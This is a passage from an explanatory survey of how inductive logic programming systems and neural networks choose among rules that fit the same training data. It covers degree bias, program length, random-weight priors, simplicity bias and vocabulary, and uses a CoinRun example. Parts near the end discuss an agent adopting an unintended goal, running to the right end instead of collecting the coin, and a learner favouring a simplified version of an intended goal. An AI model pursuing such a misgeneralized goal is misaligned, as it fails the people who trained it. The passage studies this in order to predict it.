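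Sharma and colleagues also give a higher prior probability to rules built from general predicates, which are true of many things. Their method therefore favours generality before using the data and penalizes excess coverage afterwards. The prior raised accuracy by 6.6% when the method learned from one example, but made no significant difference with five or more. On 30 standard tasks, the whole method did about as well as MDL. An approximate version beat MDL by 9.2% when all the examples were positive and by 25.9% when all were negative.

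A negative example can count in favour of a more general rule if it was chosen from the inputs that the target excludes. With the invented coin numbers, "both" excludes 99% of places and "coin" excludes 98%, so a random draw from the excluded places is slightly more likely to produce a particular ordinary place if "coin" is the target. It takes about 68 ordinary places to cancel the advantage that "both" gains from one positive example.

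A learner can also combine several rules instead of choosing one. In *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (Liu and Cropper, 2025), Popper saves each hypothesis that is at least as good as the best one so far, and the saved hypotheses then vote on new inputs. Hypotheses that classify more training examples correctly and have a lower MDL score get more weight. The method raised average accuracy by 4%. It was significantly better than a single hypothesis on 45 of 111 tasks and worse on three.

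Voting can settle a tie between rules incautiously. If the only saved hypotheses were "coin" and "right end", each would have half the total weight. Liu and Cropper's method answers yes when at least half the weight is for yes, so it would accept both a coin in the middle and a right end without a coin. Its answers would match the rule "either", which is not one of the saved hypotheses.

The table shows what each principle selects on the standard coin levels, using the invented frequencies and prior where the principle needs them:

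| Principle | Rule selected |
|---|---|
| Fewest training mistakes, with no preference about size | any of the four |
| Fewest training mistakes, then fewest literals | coin or right end |
| MDL | no rule with one rewarded place; coin or right end with enough data |
| Smallest coverage | both |
| Largest coverage, or Bennett's weakness if only yes answers count | either |
| Muggleton's score, examples drawn from the target's coverage | coin or right end up to three examples, then both |
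| Muggleton's score, inputs drawn regardless of label | coin or right end |
| Weighted vote of "coin" and "right end" | same answers as either |

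## What neural networks choose on small logical tasks

Neural networks have no explicit score like the one the designers of an ILP system write down, so researchers have to infer which rules a network tends to adopt from its behavior. This is easiest on tasks small enough for researchers to describe every consistent rule. The inputs in these tasks are short strings of yes/no features. Researchers withhold some combinations of features from training, and the trained network's answers on those combinations show which rule it adopted.

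### Rules as polynomials

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme version of this setting. The network is trained on every combination in one part of the input space and none in the rest, so its answers elsewhere depend only on its bias.

They write yes as 1 and no as −1. Any function of such features is a sum of products of features, each with its own coefficient. This sum is the function's *Fourier-Walsh expansion*. For example, the majority vote of three people is

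```
majority = ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3 − ½·x1·x2·x3
```

The degree of a product is the number of features in it. A function's *degree profile* lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. The profile of the majority vote is (¼, 0, ¾, 0), for degrees three, two, one and zero. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller number at the first position where they differ.

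An *interpolator* is a function that gives the right output on every training input. It is like a consistent rule, except that its outputs on other inputs can be any numbers. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the one with the lowest degree profile, and there is always exactly one. If two different interpolators tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a lower profile, because averaging unequal coefficients lowers the sum of their squares.

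For the coin, let x1 be 1 if a place has the coin and −1 if not, and let x2 do the same for the right end. Every function of the two features has the form a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2. The training levels require an output of 1 when both features are 1, and −1 when both are −1:

```
a + b + c + d =  1
a − b − c + d = −1
```

Adding these equations gives a + d = 0, and subtracting them gives b + c = 1. The lowest profile has d = 0, so a = 0. It also has b = c = ½, because these values minimize b² + c² when b + c = 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is therefore (x1 + x2)/2.

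| Function | Expansion | Profile (degrees 2, 1, 0) | Coin elsewhere | Right end without coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | x1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| right end | x2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| both | ½(x1 + x2 + x1·x2 − 1) | (¼, ½, ¼) | −1 | −1 |
| either | ½(x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 1) | (¼, ½, ¼) | 1 | 1 |
| minimum-degree interpolator | ½(x1 + x2) | (0, ½, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The interpolator matches none of the four rules. It outputs 0 on both conflict inputs, which is halfway between yes and no and also the average of the four rules' answers. If we need a yes or a no, we have to choose arbitrarily how to count 0. Counting it as yes gives "either", at the top of the diamond, and counting it as no gives "both", at the bottom.

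### Which networks find the lowest degree

Abbe and colleagues prove that some networks learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Their most general theorem concerns the *random features model*, which has one layer of neurons with fixed random weights and trains only the weights that combine the neurons' outputs. With d features in total, the squared coefficient of a product of k features in a typical neuron's expansion shrinks in proportion to 1/d^k, so the model needs much larger output weights for a product than for a single feature. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights, so it yields a product only when no function of lower degree fits the data.

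The theorem assumes that the target depends on only a few features, and it holds in the limit of many neurons and many features. It also requires a suitable activation function (the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs). With ReLU, a very common activation function, the preference is weaker, and the model might not replace a product of four features with a product of three. The coin levels satisfy these conditions if they also have many irrelevant features that vary at random.

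The other two theorems cover linear networks, one with a separate chain of weights for each feature and one with two fully connected layers. They show that if the starting weights are small enough, these networks almost ignore a feature that never changes during training. The theorems don't apply to the coin levels, because both features change there, always together.

For transformers, Abbe and colleagues have experiments but no proof. They trained transformers that read the whole input in both directions on three target functions with 15 features, running each task ten times. In one task, the target was x1·x2, which is 1 when the two features agree, and they withheld every input in which both were −1. The minimum-degree interpolator, x1 + x2 − 1, gives −3 on the withheld inputs, where the target gives 1. In all three tasks, the transformers learned something very close to the minimum-degree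 interpolator. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention, learned a mixture of the interpolator and the target.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can generalize well on functions built from a few low-degree products. The proof assumes an idealized learner that picks solutions that small changes to the weights barely affect, so it does not establish the same result for ordinary training.

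### Twenty features, five of them constant

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes a task on which a transformer does not learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Each input has 20 bits, and the right answer is yes only if all of them are 1. Half of the training inputs are all ones. The rest have a single 0, always among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits are always 1 in training. The test inputs are either all ones or have a single 0 among the last five bits. The trained transformer classified 100% of the test inputs correctly.

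The transformer sees only 16 of the 2^20 possible inputs in training, so 2^1,048,560 rules are consistent with the training data. Only 2^5 = 32 of these rules are conjunctions. Each negative example differs from the positive one in a single bit, so a consistent conjunction must require all of the first 15 bits to be 1, but it can require any subset of the last five.

The test separates these conjunctions well. All of them are right on the all-ones input, which makes up half the test. A conjunction that requires j of the last five bits is also right on j-fifths of the other test inputs, so its accuracy is (50 + 10j)%.

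| Learner | Last five bits required | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the fewest conditions | none | 50% |
| lgg of the positive examples | all five | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues' transformer | behaves as if all five | 100% |

The transformer thus behaved like the most specific of the 32 conjunctions, the one an lgg learner would adopt. The test can't show that it learned a conjunction, because no test input had more than one 0. A rule that answers yes whenever the number of zeros is even would give the same answers on these inputs.

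The minimum-degree interpolator fails this test. Zhou and colleagues prove that it never depends on a bit that stays constant in training, since replacing the bit with its constant value lowers the degree profile without changing any training answer. In this task, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the interpolator works out as

```
1 − (number of zeros among the first 15 bits)
```

The minimum-degree interpolator is not a conjunction, because it outputs −1 on an input with two zeros. But if we count outputs above ½ as yes, it gives the same answers as the 15-bit conjunction, the most general of the 32. The transformer and the interpolator therefore ended up at opposite ends of the ordering.

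### Short programs for a transformer

Zhou and colleagues explain the result by hypothesizing that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, and each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one transformer layer. RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but not easily learn, such as dividing a position in the input by two.

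The conjunction of all 20 bits can be written as a one-line program that searches the input for a 0 and answers no if it finds one. Ignoring the last five bits would complicate the program without improving the fit. In ILP's usual notation, however, each extra bit adds a condition, so the 20-bit conjunction is the longest of the 32. A preference for short rules therefore leads to the most general conjunction in ILP notation, but to the most specific one when the rules are written as programs.

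Zhou and colleagues say that the result does not hold for MLPs. This supports their explanation, because RASP-L describes what is easy specifically for a transformer. An MLP has separate weights for each input position and no built-in operation that searches all positions at once.

Transformers trained on short inputs handled longer ones when the task had a short RASP-L program. These tasks included counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a sequence without repeats. The transformers failed on addition and on parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), which have no short RASP-L program in their usual form. Rewriting the parity task so that the transformer recorded a running answer made a short program possible, and the transformer then generalized to longer inputs.

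The hypothesis is hard to use to predict which rule a network will adopt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program that fits a given training set is probably intractable. A person can usually compare only the programs that come to mind.

Abbe and colleagues reply that the conjunction is a boundary case, because the target depends on every input bit. They trained transformers on the product of four features, with one of them fixed at 1. When the input contained only these four features, the transformers almost recovered the full product. With a few irrelevant features added, they learned the product of the three features that were not fixed, as the minimum-degree account predicts. This fits the theory for random features, in which products become harder to fit as the total number of features grows.

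The reply is plausible, but the experiments behind it use products instead of the conjunction. We can only guess whether irrelevant bits would also make Zhou and colleagues' transformer ignore the last five bits.

Zhou and colleagues also used a different kind of transformer from Abbe and colleagues, one that reads from left to right, so each position has access only to earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues tried this restriction on products of two features, with one feature fixed at 1. When they also removed the position information that a transformer normally receives, the bias towards low degree largely disappeared in two of the eight arrangements they tried. In one of them, the transformer put 55% of the weight on the two-feature product, where the minimum-degree account predicts none. With the position information restored, the largest share was 17%. Zhou and colleagues' model had position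 information, so reading direction alone probably doesn't explain their result.

Degree and program length both measure simplicity, but they give opposite predictions on the conjunction. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that any preference among functions is a preference for simplicity in some code, which is close to Bennett's point about vocabularies. The claim that networks prefer simple rules therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies the measure of simplicity. Ebtekar et al. call low degree a reasonable heuristic but not a general rule. Their example is rounding a number down to a multiple of ten, which is easy to describe but very badly approximated by a low-degree polynomial.

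### Numbers instead of yes and no

The minimum-degree result also depends on the features having two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give an example in which the correct output is always 1 and the feature x1 is always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, but if the other features take at least three values each, a random features model with the activation (1 + z)² learns ⅖·x1 + ⅗. When x1 changes to −1, the model's output drops to ⅕.

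This model partly does what the transformer did in the conjunction task, since its answer depends on a feature that never varied. Pushkin and colleagues recover the minimum-degree result for random features either when the neurons' fixed weights are very small or when the input features are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, which generalizes the pair 1 and −1. When the input features were coded as integers, their transformers sometimes learned functions of higher degree.

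### Changing the bias

If the bias comes partly from the architecture, engineers may be able to change it. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) does this with an attention mask, a table of adjustable numbers that control how easily each input position can draw on each of the others. The table's starting values favour the interactions that the target rule needs.

| Task | Standard transformer, accuracy on withheld inputs | With the mask |
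|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of products of three neighbouring features | 4% | 99% |
| Majority of three features | 60% | 100% |

These figures are averages over five runs, and accuracy on the training part of the input space was at least 93% throughout. On the two-feature product, every run of the standard transformer got every withheld input wrong, just as the minimum-degree interpolator would. Runs on the majority task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

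Ma and colleagues also built the same pattern of interactions into the transformer's starting weights. Accuracy on the two-feature product stayed at 0% because training erased the pattern, whereas the mask had preserved it.

Like a language bias in ILP, the mask has to be designed by someone who knows something about the intended rule, in this case which features interact. Abbe and colleagues tried a correction that needs less knowledge. They penalized a transformer for changing its output when they shuffled the features, on a task whose target has a related symmetry. The error fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

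### Which functions random weights produce

Another line of research concerns networks before training. A network with random weights already computes some function. The *parameter-function map* assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this for a network with seven yes/no inputs and two layers of 40 neurons. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. By their estimate, the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions all had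 short descriptions, in agreement with an upper bound of the form

```
P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)
```

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants for the network. The estimate K(f) came from a file-compression method, but the probability of a function also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean expression.

That last measure is close to the ones ILP systems use. "Coin" and "right end", the two middle rules of the diamond, need no connective, so they rank first. "Both" needs one "and" and "either" needs one "or", so these two, at the top and bottom of the diamond, tie for last. Counting literals in clauses puts "both" ahead of "either", because an ILP program has to repeat the head for each alternative.

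The probabilities of functions under random weights matter for training if gradient descent finds consistent functions roughly in proportion to how many weight settings produce them. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this informally. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea with Bayes' theorem, using each function's probability under random weights as its prior. Only the prior then separates the consistent functions, as with Muggleton's score when inputs are drawn regardless of label, but here the prior comes from the network rather than a designer. Combined with an approximation of how the data restrict it, this prior accurately predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned.

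Mingard and colleagues also varied the prior, by changing the spread of the starting weights, while keeping the data the same. They trained a ten-layer network with seven inputs on 64 of the 128 input combinations, which leaves 2^64 consistent functions. With a small spread, the function the network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. When the spread was eight times larger, the learned functions were typically more complex than the target, and the network made many more mistakes on simple targets.

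This happens because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description. With the small spread, the probability of each function falls fast enough with description length to cancel this growth. With the large spread, it falls too slowly, so complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many of them. Even with the small spread, 1,000 training runs from different starting weights produced many different functions, so this theory predicts a distribution over rules rather than a single rule.

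Researchers often measure simplicity for transformers by *sensitivity*, the number of features that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Each of the four consistent rules has an average sensitivity of 1 over the four combinations of coin and right end, so this measure doesn't distinguish them.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, almost every random setting of a transformer's weights gives a function with at least one input where flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. The rule "both" has such an input, a place with neither feature, and so does "either", a right end with the coin. "Coin" and "right end" have none, because flipping the one feature they depend on always changes the answer. The paper predicts that for long inputs a transformer should be practically unable to learn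 FIRST, a function that depends only on the first symbol. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs with two features, but it suggests that a rule with a single condition, which an ILP search reaches first, is not automatically the easiest for a transformer to learn.

### How many inputs get a yes

One result about random weights gives the distribution of a rule's coverage, and so bears directly on generality. A *perceptron* is a single neuron that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) show that if the threshold is zero, the n features are each 0 or 1, and positive and negative weights are equally likely, then the number of inputs that get a yes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

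The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and leaves only their signs open, so there are 2^n choices. With probability 1, each choice gives a different number of yeses. An input of all zeros has a total of 0 and always gets a no, so the number of yeses is between 0 and 2^n − 1, which allows 2^n possible values. Each value therefore comes from exactly one choice of signs, and since the choices are equally likely, the values are too.

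Spreading probability evenly over coverage gives individual rules very different probabilities. With seven features, the rule that always answers no has a probability of 1/128. The seven rules that answer yes on exactly one input share a total probability of 1/128, and so do the far more numerous rules that answer yes on 64 inputs. An individual rule therefore tends to be more probable if it covers almost nothing or almost everything. Mingard and colleagues call such rules low in *entropy* because their answers are nearly all the same.

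Adding layers of ReLU neurons strengthens this tendency, as does a threshold that varies more. With very many layers, "always no" and "always yes" each approach a probability of one half. The prior thus favours both ends of the generality scale over the middle.

The coin example is small enough for us to calculate what such a prior implies given the training data. The table gives the share of random perceptrons that follow each rule, among those that fit the standard levels. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the random threshold has the same spread.

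| Features and threshold | coin | right end | both | either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, threshold zero | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| −1 or 1, threshold zero | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 or 1, random threshold | 36% | 36% | 14% | 14% |

In the first row, the perceptron follows "either" whenever both weights are positive. It follows "coin" when the coin's weight is positive and the right end's weight is negative but smaller in size, which happens half as often as both weights being positive. It can never follow "both", because two weights that are each too small to give a yes alone can't have a positive sum.

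In the second row, reversing every feature reverses the answer. The two conflict inputs are opposites, so exactly one of them gets a yes, and only "coin" and "right end" remain possible. Mingard and colleagues found the same symmetry and treat it as the one exception to the low-entropy bias, since it disappears when they add layers or a threshold. With a random threshold, "both" and "either" become possible again and are equally likely.

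All three rows use the same training levels and the same four rules. Writing "no" as −1 instead of 0 is enough to remove the preference for the most general rule. These perceptrons were not trained and fit the data only by chance, though Mingard and colleagues give some evidence that the starting bias is also the main influence on trained networks.

### No fixed direction

None of this research finds a fixed preference for general rules or for specific ones. Minimizing the degree profile cannot produce one, because a rule's degree profile stays the same when yes and no are swapped in a task, while the generality ordering reverses. The ordering reverses because the rule that gave yes most often now gives it least often. The degree profile stays the same because the swap changes the sign of every coefficient in the rule's expansion but not the squares. So if a learner that minimizes the degree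 profile picks the more general of two rules, it must pick the more specific one after the swap.

The same argument applies to the one-line program that searches for a 0. If the labels are swapped, the target of the conjunction task becomes "at least one bit is 0", and the shortest program answers yes if it finds a 0 anywhere. This is the most general of the 32 corresponding rules. If Zhou and colleagues' explanation is right, a transformer should adopt it, but an lgg learner should not.

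Two of Abbe and colleagues' examples already point in opposite directions without any swap. In the task where the target is yes if two features agree, the interpolator gives −3 when both features are −1. If we read negative outputs as no, it has become more specific than the target. In the other example, three people vote, and the first two never both vote no in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is

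```
½·(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)
```

If the first two both vote no and the third votes yes, the output is 1, although the majority votes no. This rule is more general than the target.

There is also experimental evidence of a network choosing the more general rule. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) uses a test called *partial exposure*, in which the learner sees three of the four combinations of two features. In the coin example, this is like adding an unrewarded right end without a coin to the standard levels, which leaves "coin" and "both" as the consistent rules. The missing combination is a coin away from the right end. A learner that uses the minimal rule classifies it as positive. Overall similarity gives a learner no basis for choosing, because the new case shares one feature with a positive example and one with a negative example.

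*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied this test to transformers. When a transformer learned the examples through training, it followed the minimal rule completely, which corresponds to "coin", the more general of the two. When the examples appeared only in the input, it generalized by similarity. Further training on sequences that required a rule made it use the minimal rule for examples in the input too. The same kind of network can therefore generalize differently from the same examples depending on how it receives them, and a generality ordering cannot represent that difference.

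## How vocabulary and available features decide what counts as simple

A rule that requires 20 bits to be 1 takes 20 conditions in a clause but one line in RASP-L, so whether it is short depends on the language. Its length can also vary within ILP, depending on which predicates the designers choose.

### The coin in two vocabularies

So far the learner has had a ready-made predicate, `coin(X)`. Suppose it has only predicates for how an object looks and moves, that each place holds at most one object, and that only coins are yellow, round and spinning. The rule "coin" then changes from the first form to the second:

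```
reach(X) :- coin(X).
reach(X) :- yellow(X), round(X), spins(X).
```

Suppose also that the ordinary places in the training levels contain three objects invented for this example: a yellow ball that lies still, a yellow star that spins and a red wheel that spins. The ball rules out "yellow and round", the star rules out "yellow and spinning", and the wheel rules out "round and spinning". The description therefore needs all three conditions.

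| Rule | Literals with `coin(X)` | Literals without it |
|---|---|---|
| coin | 2 | 4 |
| right end | 2 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 5 |
| either | 4 | 6 |

The levels and rewards are the same in both columns. A learner that prefers short rules has a tie between "coin" and "right end" when `coin(X)` is available, but returns "right end" when it isn't. Removing `coin(X)` also changes refinement depth in the same way. Each condition takes two steps with the operator from the earlier search, so "coin" moves from two steps below the start to six, while "right end" stays at two.

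Each original rule still covers the same places, so "coin" and "right end" remain incomparable, and the lgg learner still adopts "both", now written with four conditions. But the new vocabulary can also express rules that the old one couldn't, such as "yellow and at the right end", which lies between "both" and "right end" in generality. The number of consistent single-clause rules rises from three to nine.

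### Green, grue and the choice of language

An example that the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the mid-twentieth century makes it hard to believe that some neutral language could settle which rule is really simpler. For a fixed time t, an object is *grue* if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue. An emerald not observed before t is a conflict input, because "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give it different colours.

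Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" has to mention a time, t. But suppose someone grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means "observed before t and blue, or not observed before t and green". They would have to define "green" as "observed before t and grue, or not observed before t and bleen". Counting the conditions in a definition therefore can't tell us which language to use, because the count depends on the language.

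Goodman proposed preferring predicates that people have already used in many successful predictions, so the choice depends on a language's history as well as its logic.

### What the invariance theorem does and does not rescue

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This also depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. If U and V are universal languages, meaning that each can express any computation, there is a constant c such that for every rule f

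```
|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c
```

We can run a V program in U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter has the same length for every program. Similarly, in the coin vocabularies, adding the clause `coin(X) :- yellow(X), round(X), spins(X)` translates any program that uses `coin(X)` and adds only four literals.

The theorem implies that if one rule is shorter than another by more than 2c in one language, it is also shorter in the other. For example, a rule that needs a table of a billion arbitrary answers is more complex than "coin" in any ordinary programming language.

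The invariance theorem doesn't stop small differences in program length from depending on the vocabulary. The two coin vocabularies differ by at most four literals on any translated program, which is enough to break the tie. Between real programming languages, the constant c may be thousands of symbols. It has no upper limit across all languages, because we can always design a universal language with a one-symbol command for any rule we choose. More data doesn't help here, because "coin" and "right end" fit every standard level equally well.

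The theorem also assumes universal languages, but ILP systems often use much weaker ones. A learner with no predicates for how objects look or move may be unable to define a coin, however long the definition.

### Learners that create predicates

Some ILP systems can extend their own vocabulary. *Predicate invention* means creating a predicate that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, give the classic example of learning "grandparent" from "mother" and "father". Without invention, the program needs a clause for each of the four combinations, or 12 literals. With invention, it needs seven:

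```
inv(P,C) :- father(P,C).
inv(P,C) :- mother(P,C).
grandparent(G,C) :- inv(G,P), inv(P,C).
```

A person would call `inv` "parent". Cropper and Morel's system, Poppi, adds predicate invention to Popper. It can describe a robot moving 16 steps to the right in 10 literals instead of 17, by inventing a predicate that moves the robot four steps and using it four times.

Predicate invention also complicates the generality ordering. The two grandparent programs give the same answers, but neither θ-subsumes the other, because the invented predicate `inv` matches neither `mother` nor `father`. Cropper and Dumančić therefore treat such programs as equivalent if they have the same consequences for the target predicate.

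In the second coin vocabulary, defining `coin(X)` adds four literals, and each use removes two by replacing three conditions with one. The program is the same length with two uses and shorter with three or more, so a learner that had to find three rules about coins would invent the predicate. *Turning 30* (2020) describes invention as a way for systems to learn by expanding their background knowledge. If our learner kept `coin(X)` for its next task, "coin" and "right end" would tie again on the standard levels, so its earlier tasks would have changed which rule is shortest.

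The larger vocabulary slows the search. On a puzzle about finding duplicates in a list, where invention wasn't needed, Poppi took 91 seconds and Popper took 48.

### Networks and the easiest feature

A neural network has no list of predicates, but it can extract some features more easily than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested what happens when several features predict the label perfectly (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020). Their inputs were lists of 50 numbers. For one of these numbers, a single cut separated the positive examples from the negative ones. For each of the others, the two classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts it needed.

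The networks used only the one-cut feature. Shuffling all the banded features between examples had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the one-cut feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 banded features. Yet when the researchers removed the one-cut feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

In another test, the one-cut feature could predict only 95% of labels, while features with seven bands could predict them all. The networks still relied on the one-cut feature and scored about 95% on new examples. An ILP system that ranks rules by accuracy before length would not choose the one-cut feature if it had enough examples, though one that scores rules by the number of mistakes plus the number of literals might.

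Shah and colleagues also joined pairs of pictures, placing a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks ignored the vehicles, although one scored 95.4% on the vehicle pictures alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this task, examined networks' top-ranked components, and found that the networks generally do respond to the vehicles. Networks may therefore learn a feature that has little influence on their final answers.

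In these experiments, the number of cuts stood in for how easily a network can use a feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied this ease of use directly in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), calling it *availability*. Each of their examples had two hidden features, which they combined into an input of 100 numbers. The "core" feature had a *predictivity* of 90%, meaning it got 90% of the labels right. The "shortcut" feature's predictivity was no higher, but they made it more available by multiplying its signal by factors as large as 64 or more. They then compared how much the network relied on each feature with how much the statistically best classifier did.

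When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold, deeper networks relied on it more than shallower ones did.

The same thing happened with images. A standard network, ResNet-18, had to classify pictures containing a circle and a square. The colour of each shape indicated the class. The network relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more reliable. In photographs where the background suggested the wrong kind of bird, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks more accurate.

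### When the architecture changes the cost

Hermann and colleagues prove that availability creates no such bias in an idealized two-layer linear network. But with the ReLU activation function, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the feature puts the two classes. If we convert the predictivities into values of μ, the network becomes more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the first is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the second. This estimate is rough because the proof uses an approximation and assumes that each class has little spread.

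Later work also traces part of the simplicity bias to the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a form of it in common networks even without gradient descent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed the activation function while keeping the data the same. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of an object, and both predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the object was informative.

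Teney and colleagues then trained two new activation functions, one to favour each half. Each function made networks rely more on the half it was trained to favour. But after enough training, even the network tuned for objects relied mainly on digits. The activation function changed how simple one feature was relative to the other, but didn't fully remove the preference for digits.

The simplicity bias doesn't always help. ReLU was close to the best activation function for classifying images, but on 16 tabular data sets, learned activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. The learned functions allowed the output to change more sharply, as it does at the yes/no splits in a decision tree.

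*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with MLPs on features that were each the parity of a hidden half of their bits. Paren lowered availability by adding bits and lowered predictivity by flipping some of the labels. The transformers did better with flipped labels, and the MLPs did better with long features. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

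How hard parity was to learn also depended on the training budget. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, the transformer reliably learned parities on 16 bits. When every example was new, it failed above 10 bits, because the greater variety slowed its training. Whether a network can learn a given feature can therefore depend on its training schedule.

### From measured costs to predicted choices

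Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measured the description length of each feature separately and then predicted which one a network would use. The network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark that could help predict the answer.

To measure the cost of one feature, they shuffled all the others and trained networks on increasing amounts of data. The cost L is the total extra error, in bits, that the networks make on new examples before they have learned the feature. A feature that networks learn from few examples is cheap. Marty and colleagues then predict that a network trained on N examples will choose the feature with the smallest

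```
L + N·D
```

where D is the number of extra bits of error per example that remain after learning. Suppose shape costs 800 bits more than colour but saves 0.1 bits per example. The network should switch from colour to shape at 8,000 examples. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks changed over gradually.

More data sometimes led networks away from the intended feature, the digit's shape. When the watermarks were more reliable than shape but harder to learn, networks relied on shape most with a medium amount of data and shifted to the watermarks as the amount of data increased.

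D is the same for two consistent rules, so if "right end" is simpler than "coin", the formula predicts that the network will never switch to "coin", however many standard levels it is trained on.

### Pretraining as background knowledge

According to Cropper and Dumančić, choosing suitable background knowledge is crucial in ILP, and experts often write it by hand. A network can acquire something similar through *pretraining*, or training on other data before it learns the task. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to use, though they did not test this. A network that had already learned to recognize objects might use "coin" easily as a feature, while one with random weights would have to learn what a coin looks like from the levels. The two networks could then adopt different rules after the same training on the task.

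Pretraining does not guarantee that the intended rule becomes the cheaper one, since it may make the unintended feature cheap as well.

Even data that favour the intended rule may not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue this from *singular learning theory*, which applies Bayesian statistics to models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by a number λ, which is lower if a wider region of nearby weights does almost as well. Let Δλ be how much more complex the accurate solution is, and let Δℓ be how much more error per example the simple one makes. After n examples, the log odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

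```
Δλ·ln(n) − Δℓ·n
```

If Δλ is 5 and Δℓ is 0.01, the simple solution is favoured until about 4,200 examples. A learner could therefore favour a simplified version of an intended goal that has many exceptions, although it would favour the accurate version with enough data. If the two solutions fit equally well, Δℓ is zero and the odds in favour of the simple one keep growing with n. Training on additional standard CoinRun levels would then strengthen the preference for whichever rule has the lower λ.

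The formula describes Bayesian learning, and the idea that it also applies to gradient descent is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this hypothesis with one experiment, in which transformers approached a simpler solution during training before settling on a more complex one. Pretraining would affect the calculation through the prior, which changes only smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

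### Measuring cost before making a prediction

It is circular to conclude that "right end" was the simpler rule because an agent ran to the right end, unless there is other evidence that the rule is simpler. To predict which rule the agent will adopt, we need to know beforehand which predicates it has and how much each one adds to a rule's complexity.

The designers of an ILP system can write down its predicates, measure of size and order of search, but the designers of a network have to measure how easily it learns each rule. In CoinRun, they could train some new agents on levels where only the coin predicts the reward and others on levels where only the right end does, then compare how much data each group needs. These agents should have the same architecture, starting weights and training budget as the agent whose behaviour the designers want to predict, since all of these can change how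 much data is needed.

Researchers should not use the ambiguous levels to estimate how available a feature is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. Measuring availability where the features overlap can therefore confuse it with how well the feature predicts the label.

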